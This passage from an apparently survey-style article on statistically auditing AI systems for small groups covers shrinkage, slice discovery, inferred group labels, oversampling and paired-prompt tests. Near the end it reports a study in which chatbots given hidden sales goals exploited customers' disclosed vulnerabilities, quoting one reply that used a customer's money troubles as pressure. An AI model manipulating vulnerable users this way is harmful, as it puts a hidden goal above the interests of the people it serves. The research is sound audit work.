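A test of structured regression used 73,988 hospital admissions as the ground truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 to estimate six measures of how well a model predicted readmission. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and their coverage, averaged over all groups, was about right. Two simpler methods that shrink every group's estimate towards a common average did almost as well, though structured regression tended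 to be best for the small groups. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from shrinkage rather than from using the groups' attributes.

The same paper applies structured regression to a known disparity in speech recognition. In 4,282 recordings, five commercial recognisers had the highest word error rates for Black men and the lowest for white women. The regression shrank both groups' estimates towards the middle, and shrank them further when the analysis used one average per speaker, because there were only 105 speakers. The smaller gap may be closer to the truth, but a reader who saw only the regression estimates would not know that the raw gap was larger.

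Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate ones. The combined effect was significant when they treated the recordings as independent (p < 0.001), but not when they averaged by speaker. They concluded that the data supported separate effects that add up, but did not rule out a combined one.

### Borrowing through scores

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) estimate error rates from the scores behind a model's decisions. A medical model, for example, might give each patient a risk score and make an error when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Miller and colleagues fit a distribution to the scores, such as a normal curve whose average and spread depend on the patient's group, health and true outcome. They then simulate many scores from the fitted distribution and calculate the error rates from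 those.

Comparing average harm scores can take far less data than counting failures. Suppose a grader scores every chatbot reply for harm, the scores follow a normal curve, and the 0.1% of replies above a threshold count as failures. A group whose average score is 0.76 standard deviations higher would have a failure rate of 1%. Detecting that shift 80% of the time takes about 11 conversations, compared with about 300 if the auditor counts failures.

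The 1% could be wrong because it comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from observed failures. A group with an ordinary average score could still have ten times as many failures if the worst replies have a different cause from the mediocre ones. The method assumes that the fitted curve can represent how groups differ, which is hardest to check in the tail, where rare failures lie.

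Miller and colleagues found their model-based estimates more accurate than raw ones for small groups. Herlihy and colleagues, who used data from the same study of diabetes patients, found model-based metrics less accurate than structured regression, and the intervals for these metrics contained the true value much less often than they should. They also note that the model-based method doesn't apply directly to measures without an underlying score, such as word error rate.

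### Synthetic test data

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generator on the whole test set and ask it for many new records from the small group. They run the model under test on these synthetic people and measure its performance. The generator adds no information about the group. It can help only by learning patterns across the whole dataset, such as how age relates to illness, and applying them to a group with few real records. The method therefore assumes that those patterns hold in the small group too.

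The generator also produces the correct answers used to score the model. If a disease shows itself differently in the small group, the synthetic patients may have the majority's symptoms, and the test will overstate the model's accuracy for that group.

Van Breugel and colleagues measure uncertainty by training several generators and calculating an interval from the spread of their results. In their experiments, these intervals covered the true performance better than the alternatives did. But all the generators are trained on the same real data, so if the few real members of the group are unusual, the generators may all make the same error. The method was designed for tables of data. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a set of simulated users, who may also behave too much like the majority.

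### Tests on language models

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested empirical Bayes as a way to estimate the accuracy of four small language models on each of many question topics. The method averages a topic's raw accuracy with a regression's prediction, and gives the raw figure more weight when it is more precise. Its mean squared error was on average 30% lower than raw accuracy's and 20% lower than the regression's. The median reduction in error relative to raw accuracy was 19% with 10 questions in every topic and 14% with 50. The regression alone was 10% better than raw accuracy with 10 questions but 52% worse with 50, so predictions are a poor replacement for a group's own data once there is a fair amount of it.

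Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, suggest that the gains from pooling depend on what else the auditor knows. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 34 types of task, with about 27 graded questions each. The raw estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pooling them towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also grouped related tasks and used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

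The next test used 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. With a tenth of the ratings, the quarter of groups with the least precise raw estimates had 95% intervals averaging 15 points. The best pooled method, which used an AI judge's scores and features of the conversation, cut that average to 7 points. Pooling helped these groups most, and they also had the lowest user satisfaction.

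Neither study tested failures as rare as one in a hundred. Kawano and colleagues give a group's own estimate the weight

weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's estimate).

If an auditor calculates the sampling variance from the data of a group with no failures, the variance is zero. The group's observed rate then gets a weight of 1, so the estimate stays at 0% with no pooling. The beta-binomial model avoids this problem.

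Hierarchical models are also increasingly used in other kinds of evaluation. *DEPART* (2026) uses one to separate the effect of a language from its interaction with particular models and benchmarks, in data where many combinations had only a single trial. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on a test of AI agents, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Stability is weaker evidence for a method than accuracy, because a strong prior keeps even a wrong estimate stable.

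### Checking whether the groups are similar enough

An auditor can check a pooled model by fitting it to part of the data and comparing its estimates with the raw rates in the rest. The held-out rates are noisy too, so the comparison makes every method look worse than it is. With a separate held-out sample, the correction is

squared error ≈ (pooled estimate − held-out rate)² − variance of the held-out rate.

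This estimate is far too noisy for one small group, so the auditor has to average it over many groups. In Kawano and colleagues' test on user ratings, uncorrected cross-validation overstated the chosen method's error fourfold. Their corrected version, which also accounts for the overlap between the parts of the data, came within 7% of the true error.

That test weighted each group by its share of traffic. This is reasonable for a product manager, but a method could do badly on the smallest groups with little effect on its overall score. An auditor should calculate the error separately for small groups. Another check is to take a group with thousands of conversations, compute the pooled estimate using only 20 of them, and compare it with the rate across all of the group's conversations. This shows whether large groups' rates can be predicted from one another, though small groups' rates may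 be harder to predict.

Miller and colleagues compare their fitted curve with a flexible one that makes few assumptions and uses only each group's own data. If the flexible curve predicts held-out scores better, they revise the model. If no version succeeds, they advise returning to the raw estimate. Checks like this cannot detect a biased sample, because the held-out data have the same bias.

The auditor should publish the raw count, the raw rate with its exact interval, and the pooled estimate with its own interval. In the example, the auditor would report "two failures in 20, or 10% (1.2% to 31.7%); pooled estimate 1.8% (0.5% to 4.0%)". A large difference between the two estimates justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the group is an outlier. Even if the original prior were correct, about 2% of groups with 20 conversations would have two or more failures.

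Readers also need to know how much the estimate depends on the prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines partial pooling with imprecise probability, which replaces a single prior with a range of them. A simple version is to report estimates for several prior strengths. For two failures in 20, these would range from 1.2% to 5.5%. Reporting that range represents the evidence more fairly than reporting only 1.8%.

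### Which number should decide

The pooled estimate is the right basis for decisions that depend on average error over many groups, such as forecasting the total number of failures or dividing a budget for improvements. If a developer divided the budget using raw rates, much of it would go to tiny groups in which one conversation happened to fail.

To decide whether the system is safe enough for one group, the auditor should use an upper limit on that group's failure rate. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a danger threshold of 25% correct answers, where an estimate of 24.9% is hardly more reassuring than one of 25.1%. But the upper limit of a pooled interval can be far too low. The table compares one-sided 95% limits from the group's own data with those from the original prior.

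| Data from the group | Upper limit from its own data | Pooled upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| No conversations | 100% | 2.4% |
| No failures in 20 | 13.9% | 2.1% |
| Two failures in 20 | 28.3% | 3.5% |

If the developer had set a failure-rate limit of 5% and relied on the pooled method, it would have certified a group that nobody had tested, as well as the group with a true failure rate of 10%.

Better intervals reduce this problem but don't remove it. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, construct pooled intervals that don't require the true rates to follow a normal distribution. These intervals are guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, on average across the groups. With 100 groups, that guarantee could hold even if the intervals for five outlier groups never contained the true rate, as long as the intervals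 for the other 95 always did. Fogliato and colleagues, who use these intervals, warn against testing hypotheses about individual groups as if each interval had its own guarantee. They add that someone interested in only a few groups shouldn't choose a method for its average error across all groups.

A pooled upper limit suits questions about the typical case. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether access to language models helped beginners complete laboratory tasks. Few people completed each task, so the researchers pooled the results across tasks. They estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, and that an effect above 2.62 times was improbable. The effect on an unusual task could still exceed this limit.

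When a failure would seriously harm a named group, the auditor should base certification on the upper limit for the failure rate calculated from that group's data alone. For milder failures, a limit that also uses data from other groups is defensible if the statistical model has predicted rates in comparable small groups well and its prior allows for a group whose rate is far from the rest.

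## Groups nobody named or recorded

The methods described so far need a list of groups and a record of who belongs to each. Auditors of AI systems often have neither. Training on user feedback can make a system harm people who have only their writing style in common, and chatbot logs seldom record a user's ethnicity, disability or schooling. An auditor can search the failures for unlisted groups and use a classifier to guess missing group labels. Both methods introduce errors, which tend to be worst for small groups.

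### Fair to each sex and each race, but not to a combination

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four groups are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so separate audits by sex and by race would find nothing wrong. The EEOC's reason for not requiring checks on combinations would be wrong in this case.

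Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen by accident. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up study in which common methods for making classifiers fairer often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

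To compare groups of different sizes, Kearns and colleagues define

unfairness = group's share of the population × gap between its rate and the overall rate.

For Black women in the example, this is 25% × 50 percentage points, or 0.125. An auditor chooses a limit and looks for any group above it.

This definition gives almost no weight to small groups. The group in the chatbot example makes up 0.5% of conversations and its failure rate is 0.9 points above the average, so its unfairness is only 0.000045. With a limit of 0.025, a system could fail every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population and still pass. Kearns and colleagues accept this because an auditor can't estimate a tiny group's failure rate from limited data. But a group's share of the population is a poor guide to how much data it has, as with the 2% cut-off in hiring. An auditor interested in small groups would do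 better to rank them by strength of evidence, using a measure such as an exact p-value.

### Searching for the worst gap

With 30 yes/no attributes, there are more than a billion ways to choose which ones to combine, so checking them one by one is impractical. An auditor can instead turn the search into a training problem. The auditor gives each failure a score of 1 minus the overall failure rate, and each success a score of minus the overall failure rate. If the overall rate is 1%, a failure scores 0.99 and a success scores -0.01. Adding up the scores of a group's members and dividing by the total number of observations gives the group's share of observations times the gap between its failure rate and the overall rate. The auditor then trains a model to select the group with the highest total score, using only the permitted attributes.

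Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as the standard learning-theory problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no rule predicts perfectly. Under the usual assumptions of computer science, no algorithm can always solve it quickly, even if the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary training methods often work well in practice, but they aren't guaranteed to, so failing to find a group with a higher failure rate doesn't prove that none exists.

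They tried the approach on records of 1,994 American communities. One model predicted which communities had high rates of violent crime. A second searched for groups in which the first mislabelled low-crime communities as high-crime unusually often. A group could be any set of communities for which some weighted sum of 18 attributes, mostly about race, exceeded a threshold. Whenever the second model found a group above the limit, the first was penalised and adjusted. Thousands of rounds produced a range of trade-offs, from a 12% error rate with an unfairness of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no unfairness. Always predicting low crime would have given a 30% error rate.

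The experiment shows that the search can be fast enough to use during training. But Kearns and colleagues treated the 1,994 communities as the whole population and didn't check the results on others, so the experiment doesn't establish that the groups were real. A weighted sum of 18 attributes is also hard to explain to anyone who has to fix the problem.

### Clusters of failures

Conversations have few recorded attributes to combine. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing language models, notes that early methods for finding poorly served groups relied on recorded categories, which may not include the relevant one. Later methods find these groups by looking for patterns in the content. Researchers call the groups slices and the search for them slice discovery.

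A typical method converts each failed conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then clusters failures with similar embeddings and uses a language model to describe what each cluster has in common, such as "the user mentions a recent bereavement". The auditor then has to find every conversation that fits the description, including the successful ones, and compare their failure rate with that of other conversations.

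That last step is easy to skip, but a cluster means little without it. If 40 of a chatbot's 400 failures concern homework, and so do a tenth of all its conversations, the chatbot fails on homework no more often than it does overall. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares several ways to produce descriptions of a model's failures. One gives GPT-4o only the questions the model got wrong, and another asks it how those differ from the questions the model got right. The second seems better suited to finding differences in failure rates, because a trait shared by all the failures may be just as common among the successes.

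An auditor can also ask people to help with the grouping. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that detect toxic comments. An algorithm chose which errors to show an annotator, who said whether they belonged to the same slice. On several slices, choosing the errors the algorithm was least sure about gave competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels. People had already defined those slices, so the test measures how few labels the method needs to recover a known group. A group that nobody has thought of may be harder to find.

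Some tools write their own test questions instead of searching existing conversations. *ProbeLLM* (2026) does this and then clusters the failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.86), which the paper interprets as more diverse weaknesses. This may be partly because more failures give a clustering algorithm more to divide. Generated questions can show that a weakness exists, but not how often real users encounter it.

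Potts and Sudhof ran the largest recent search of real conversations. They read samples of transcripts themselves and defined eight patterns of unnoticed failure, such as "the confidence trap", in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Language models marked small signals in the conversations, such as a user expressing frustration, and then assigned patterns from a summary of those signals. Two models agreed on the patterns more often this way than when they worked from the raw transcripts.

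More than 99% of the unnoticed failures fitted at least one of the seven specific patterns. That share is less impressive because the most common pattern, "the walkaway", covers conversations that end abruptly, most of which had only one user message. The patterns describe how a conversation went wrong but don't identify which users were affected, so an auditor looking for a poorly served group would have to compare how often each pattern occurs among different kinds of user.

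### Why a discovered group needs fresh data

Kearns and colleagues point out that an auditor of any imperfect system could define a group as the people it failed, find a 100% failure rate, and accuse the system of being unfair to them. Searching over many possible groups leads to a milder version of the same error, because it favours groups that happen to contain failures.

If a chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations for every group, a search through 200 groups of 50 conversations each will almost certainly find a group with at least one failure. Fifty new conversations from that group would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

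In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) test JANUS, a procedure that separates the search from the confirmation.

1. The auditor lists yes/no properties to test, such as "the question is longer than average", without looking at the failures in the data for the audit.
2. The auditor divides the data into a discovery set and a holdout set.
3. For each property, the auditor calculates the gap in failure rates between the discovery examples that have it and those that don't.
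4. The auditor shuffles the yes/no labels among the discovery examples to create 100 or 200 "decoy" properties, which can be related to failure only by chance. These show how large a gap chance produces, and the auditor uses them to set a threshold.
5. The auditor recalculates each selected gap on the holdout set, and reports it only if it has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

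The threshold in step 4 keeps the estimated share of false discoveries at or below 10%:

estimated false share = (number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass.

If six of ten properties pass and so do 5% of the decoys, chance would account for about 0.5 of the six, or 8%.

Repantis and colleagues first applied JANUS to 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which involved long chains. The three largest gaps in the discovery set shrank in the holdout set, as expected when the most extreme results are selected. The largest fell from 67 points to 48.

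On samples from two public benchmarks, a search tool called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties on its own list. The samples contained only 150 and 115 questions, so this doesn't show that SliceLine's groups were false.

The decoys seem unnecessary. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with the same 10% limit and holdout check, confirmed the same six properties. In simulations with no real patterns, it confirmed at least one false pattern about 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS. The holdout check was more useful than the decoys because it cut both methods' false reports by more than half.

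For rare failures, an exact test on the holdout set would work better than a minimum gap of ten points. An auditor who uses clusters of failures to suggest groups needs a separate batch of data for that step too, because the failures that suggested a group can't also be evidence for it. All of one person's conversations should go into the same set. Otherwise, an unusual user could create a pattern in the discovery set and then confirm it in the holdout set.

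### What the search costs

Suppose the chatbot's data include 600 conversations from a group with the tenfold gap. The table shows the chance of detecting the gap when the auditor named the group in advance, when the group was one of 250 listed groups of the same size, and when the auditor searched half the data and confirmed the results on the other half.

| Method | Failures needed | Chance of detecting the gap |
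|---|---|---|
| One group named in advance | 3 in 600 | 94% |
| 250 listed groups, Bonferroni correction | 6 in 600 | 56% |
| 250 groups, searched and then confirmed | 2 in the first 300, then 3 in the other 300 | 46% |

In the last row, about nine groups without a gap pass the search by chance, so the auditor has to correct for about ten tests in the second half. Splitting the data therefore detects the gap less often than correcting for all 250 tests. If the auditor can list every candidate group before seeing any failures, it is better to use all the data and correct for the whole list, or to use simultaneous bounds like those of Cherian and Candès. A split is necessary when a person or a language model invented the groups after reading the failures, because nobody can count the groups they might have invented instead.

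The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of possible groups. Kearns and colleagues note that estimating the rates of all 2^*d* combinations of *d* attributes to within ε takes a sample proportional to *d*/ε². Going from 15 attributes to 30 raises the number of combinations from about 33,000 to more than a billion but only doubles the data required. Halving the error quadruples it. For small groups and rare failures, the precision required therefore affects the sample size more than the number of groups does.

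Small evaluations can confirm only large gaps. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits the size of their own, each containing one real pattern. Half the examples had the relevant property, and the other half failed 40% of the time. JANUS confirmed a 15-point difference in failure rates less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time.

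### Guessing who belongs to a group

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a chatbot treats a group that makes up 2% of its 10,000 users, but has no record of who belongs. A classifier applied to users' messages correctly labels 90% of the group's members and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else. It therefore labels 180 of the 200 members and 196 of the 9,800 other users, so only 48% of those it labels belong to the group, even though it classifies 98% of all users correctly.

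If the chatbot fails 10% of members and 1% of other users, the labelled set should contain 18 failures among members and about 2 among the rest. The failure rate across all 376 people in the set would then be about 5.3%, so a tenfold gap would look like a fivefold one. The same classifier does much worse with smaller groups.

| Group's share of users | Labelled people who belong to the group | Apparent failure rate (true rate 10%) |
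|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 48% | 5.3% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 1.4% |

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) takes an approach called quantification, which estimates how common a group is in a set of records without deciding who belongs to it. In a simple version,

group's true share = (share labelled − 2%) / (90% − 2%).

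The chatbot fails 118 users, and the classifier labels about 20 of them, or 16.9%, as group members. The formula gives a true share of 17%, or 20 people. Applying the formula to all 10,000 users gives 200 members. Dividing 20 by 200 recovers the group's true failure rate of 10%.

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare. If there are only ten failures and the classifier assigns none of them to the group, the group's estimated share of the failures is negative. The correction also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for people who experience a failure and people who don't. A dialect classifier may recognise people with the strongest dialect most easily, and the chatbot may serve those people worst. The corrected failure rate would then be too high.

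### Race inferred from surname and address

American lenders have faced this problem for years. They may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, but still have to show that they don't discriminate. Regulators have filled the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places. It assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated:

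probability of a race ∝ share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race who live in the area.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and the applicant's area is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and two in 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives a Black-to-white ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, so the applicant has a 43% chance (0.6 out of 1.4) of being Black. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which led to a $98 million settlement.

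Critics found that BISG tended to exaggerate gaps, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood, where 70 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. It rejects everyone in a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An analyst who assigns each person to the more likely group counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B, and so reports approval rates of 100% and 0%. The gap grows from 40 points to 100 because the neighbourhood predicts both group and approval.

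Chen and colleagues suggest counting each person partly in each group instead. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. This gives exactly 70% and 30%, because the lender treats neighbours alike whatever their group. The weighted method underestimates the gap if the lender favours A over B within a neighbourhood, and overestimates it if the lender favours B.

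They tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race, using only the applicant's location to estimate race. Assigning applicants to groups overestimated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting underestimated them. When the probability required to assign someone to a group was raised from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overestimate tended to grow.

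For many AI failures, inferring race from neighbourhood would understate the gap between groups, the reverse of the usual bias, because these failures depend on the person more than the place. Suppose a speech recogniser fails 10% of group B and 1% of group A in both neighbourhoods, so the overall failure rates are 3.7% in the rich neighbourhood and 7.3% in the poor one. Assigning people to the more likely group gives an estimated gap of 3.6 points, and weighting by probability gives 1.4, but the true gap is 9. An auditor who expects inferred race to exaggerate disparities, as it did in lending, could easily dismiss a serious problem.

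### Bounds from two separate datasets

BISG combines one dataset that has outcomes but no race with another that has race but no outcomes. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that two such datasets, however large, can generally only narrow the gap between groups to a range. They can determine the exact gap if the information they share, such as an address, perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome.

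The range follows from simple counting. Suppose that among people with the same address code, a share *s* belongs to the group and a share *f* meets a failure. Then

lowest possible failure rate for the group = max(0, *s* + *f* − 1) / *s*,

highest possible failure rate for the group = min(*s*, *f*) / *s*.

If the group makes up 2% of an area and 1% of the area's users experience a failure, the group's failure rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the failures happened to its members, to 50%, if all of them did. An auditor averages these limits over all areas, weighting each area by the number of group members who live there.

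Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, with county, income or both as the shared information. The ranges all contained the true gap in approval rates, but they were wide and all included zero. More applications would have narrowed them only a little, because almost all the uncertainty came from the missing link between the datasets. In a second study, on doses of the drug warfarin, genetic data predicted race well enough to give much narrower ranges.

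Bounds from these formulas will almost never prove that a small group has a high rate of rare failures. The lowest possible rate for the group is above zero only where the share of people outside the group is smaller than the failure rate. If the chatbot fails 0.1% of users, the shared information would have to identify group members with more than 99.9% certainty.

Failure rates by area can be more useful for certifying that a group's failure rate is low. If every member of a group lives in an area where the group is at least half the population, and no area has a failure rate above 0.1%, then the group's rate can't exceed 0.2%. This calculation needs no individual labels and no assumption about how the failures are distributed. It works only for groups whose members live close together, which rules out most disabilities.

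An auditor can get a single number instead of a range by assuming, as the weighted method does, that group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same address. Kallus and colleagues consider this unrealistic for crude clues such as surname and location. The assumption also rules out the failures an AI auditor most wants to find, those that depend on the person's speech, writing or disability.

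### Whether to collect sensitive labels

Asking users is the obvious alternative, but many have good reasons not to answer. Kallus and colleagues note that patients are reluctant to tell health organisations their race because they fear discrimination. A database of users' ethnicity, health or religion could leak, or its owner could later use it for advertising or to treat people differently. Some officials also object to how holding such data affects an organisation, as the EEOC's chair did before the commission voted to stop collecting workforce figures.

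Yet refusing to collect labels doesn't stop a system from treating groups differently, and it makes the difference harder to prove. It may not protect privacy much either, because an auditor without labels may infer ethnicity from names or messages. That creates a sensitive record about every user without asking, and in the example above more than half of the people labelled as members weren't members. Asking users to volunteer the information seems more respectful. American lenders are allowed to do this to check their compliance with the law, if applicants understand that their answers won't affect the decision. But volunteers may differ from those who decline.

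The European Union has moved towards allowing the collection of sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. The original AI Act of 2024 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, who needed such data to detect and correct bias. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later. It extends the exception to developers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so a company that runs an ordinary chatbot can now rely on it too.

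The European Commission also wanted to relax the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In January the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. Parliament and the member states kept the stricter standard, according to Lewis Silkin.

Strict necessity probably requires a company to show that less intrusive data can't answer the question. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues could help it do so. The company has a good argument that it needs labels if its existing data are compatible both with no gap and with one that would seriously harm a group, but a much weaker argument if the data already rule out a harmful gap. The exception permits companies to use sensitive data, but it doesn't require users to provide any.

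## Collecting more evidence about a small group

Someone testing an AI system can usually collect more data about a small group, whereas an analyst studying hiring is limited to the people who applied. The tester can sample extra conversations from the group, or send the same request twice with one detail about the user changed. A language model can also simulate the user, but simulated users are hardest to trust for the groups with the least real data.

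### Sampling the group more heavily

In the chatbot example, 80% power requires 300 conversations from the group, and a random sample must contain 60,000 conversations to include that many. If the logs record who belongs to the group, the auditor can sample those 300 directly. This divides the sample size by 200, the inverse of the group's share of conversations.

Oversampling distorts the overall failure rate, but the distortion is easy to undo. Suppose the logs hold 10 million conversations, 50,000 of them from the group, and the auditor draws 5,000 from each side. On average, 50 of the group's conversations and 5 of the others will be failures. The raw rate is then 55 in 10,000, or 0.55%, about five times too high. Weighting each side by its true share restores the 0.1045% calculated earlier:

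overall rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*,

where *g* is the group's share of all conversations, *a* is its failure rate in the sample and *b* is everyone else's. The auditor can get the same result by counting each conversation as many times as the number it stands for, here 10 for the group and 1,990 for the rest. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

The best split depends on the question. For the most precise overall rate, the classical method is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes as sampling each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the example, this gives the group about 156 of 10,000 conversations, three times its share of a random sample, but would detect the tenfold gap only 46% of the time. Comparing the group with everyone else requires a more even split. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset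 Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, Singh (2026) studied rare cases that are weighted up to count as much as common ones, and found that equal samples beat proportional ones by a factor of 1/[4*g*(1 − *g*)] when both kinds of case vary equally. The same factor applies to a difference between two averages, and is about 50 for a group with a 0.5% share (*g* = 0.005).

Neyman allocation also requires knowing each group's standard deviation in advance. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that the method sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when the standard deviations were estimated. This problem is severe when failures are rare. If a pilot sample of 50 conversations from a group contains no failures, the group's estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns it no further conversations. Auditors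 should therefore set a minimum sample size for each group they care about.

Even an imperfect classifier helps if the logs don't record membership. In the earlier example, the group made up 0.5% of users but 18% of the people the classifier labelled as members. An auditor could therefore find 300 conversations from members by reading about 1,600 labelled ones, provided that a reader can confirm who belongs. The auditor would also need a sample of unlabelled conversations, because the classifier misses some members and the chatbot may treat them differently from those it labels.

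### The same request with one detail changed

Oversampling can show that an AI system fails more often for a group, but not why. The group's members may ask harder questions. A tester can rule this out by sending each prompt twice, changing only a signal of group membership, such as a name or a sentence about a disability.

| | Fails without the signal | Succeeds without the signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
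| Fails with the signal | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Succeeds with the signal | 6 | 1,956 | 1,962 |
| Total | 26 | 1,974 | 2,000 |

McNemar's test uses only the 24 pairs that disagree. If the signal made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is 1.1%, which doubles to a two-sided p-value of 0.023. A common approximation is

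χ² = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 6,

which gives a p-value of 0.014. The mid-P correction gives 0.015. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, concluded that the approximation and the mid-P version are both better than the exact test. With few disagreements mid-P is the safer of the two, and *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares classifiers this way, switches to it below 20.

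A tester who treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would compare 38 failures in 2,000 with 26 in 2,000, and a Z-test would give a p-value of 0.13. That test allows for the possibility that one set happened to contain harder prompts, which can't happen in a paired design because both sets contain the same prompts.

The gain depends on how many prompts fail both ways. If none of the failures had coincided, 38 pairs would have failed only with the signal and 26 only without it, and McNemar's approximation would also have given 0.13. Rare failures seldom coincide, so pairing saves less data for them. The exact test also can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreeing pairs. If the signal raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, and every prompt that fails without it also fails with it, an 80% chance of detection takes about 880 pairs. (The earlier figure of 300 conversations assumed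 a one-sided test and a known rate for everyone else.)

The tester should also report the size of the effect. Here the signal adds 12 failures per 2,000 prompts, or 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.1.

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some pairs will disagree by chance. McNemar's test accounts for this because chance disagreements are equally likely to go in either direction. Prompts written from the same template tend to fail together, which the test doesn't account for, so they need the clustered methods described earlier.

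The extra words may also affect the output more than the identity they convey, as they seemed to in Moure and colleagues' transcription tests. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of chatbot replies to people in distress, has a good way to check for this. It adds one sentence, such as "I'm disabled" or "I'm Muslim", before an otherwise unchanged post. It tests nine marginalised identities and four majority ones, plus "student" and "teacher", so a tester can separate the effect of a particular identity from the effect of disclosing anything.

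### Customers who disclose a vulnerability

A company can give its customer-service chatbot a sales goal that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used paired messages to test whether chatbots with such a goal exploit customers who mention a vulnerability. Williams and colleagues had studied targeting that a model learned from feedback, whereas in this study any targeting would come from the company's instructions.

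The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to accept a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They first asked each of 15 models to choose 20 times without any goal, and kept a decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the company's goal. Each customer message disclosed one of four vulnerabilities (distress, lack of money, little knowledge of the subject, or nobody to ask) or stated the opposite. For example, they paired "Money is extremely tight for me right now" with "Money is not an issue for me right now". They used five versions of the company's instructions and collected two replies to each message, for a total of 619,600 replies.

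Two language models judged whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the disclosure, meaning that it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to comply. Told to promote the voucher, one model began its advice to a customer short of money with "Considering how tight things are right now". Expressing sympathy did not count. The measure of targeting is a difference in differences:

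targeting = (rise in exploitation when the customer is vulnerable) − (rise in exploitation when the customer is not),

where each rise compares replies with and without the goal. This removes any general increase in pushiness. It also allows for replies that exploit the control sentence, for example by urging a customer with plenty of money to buy the dearer option.

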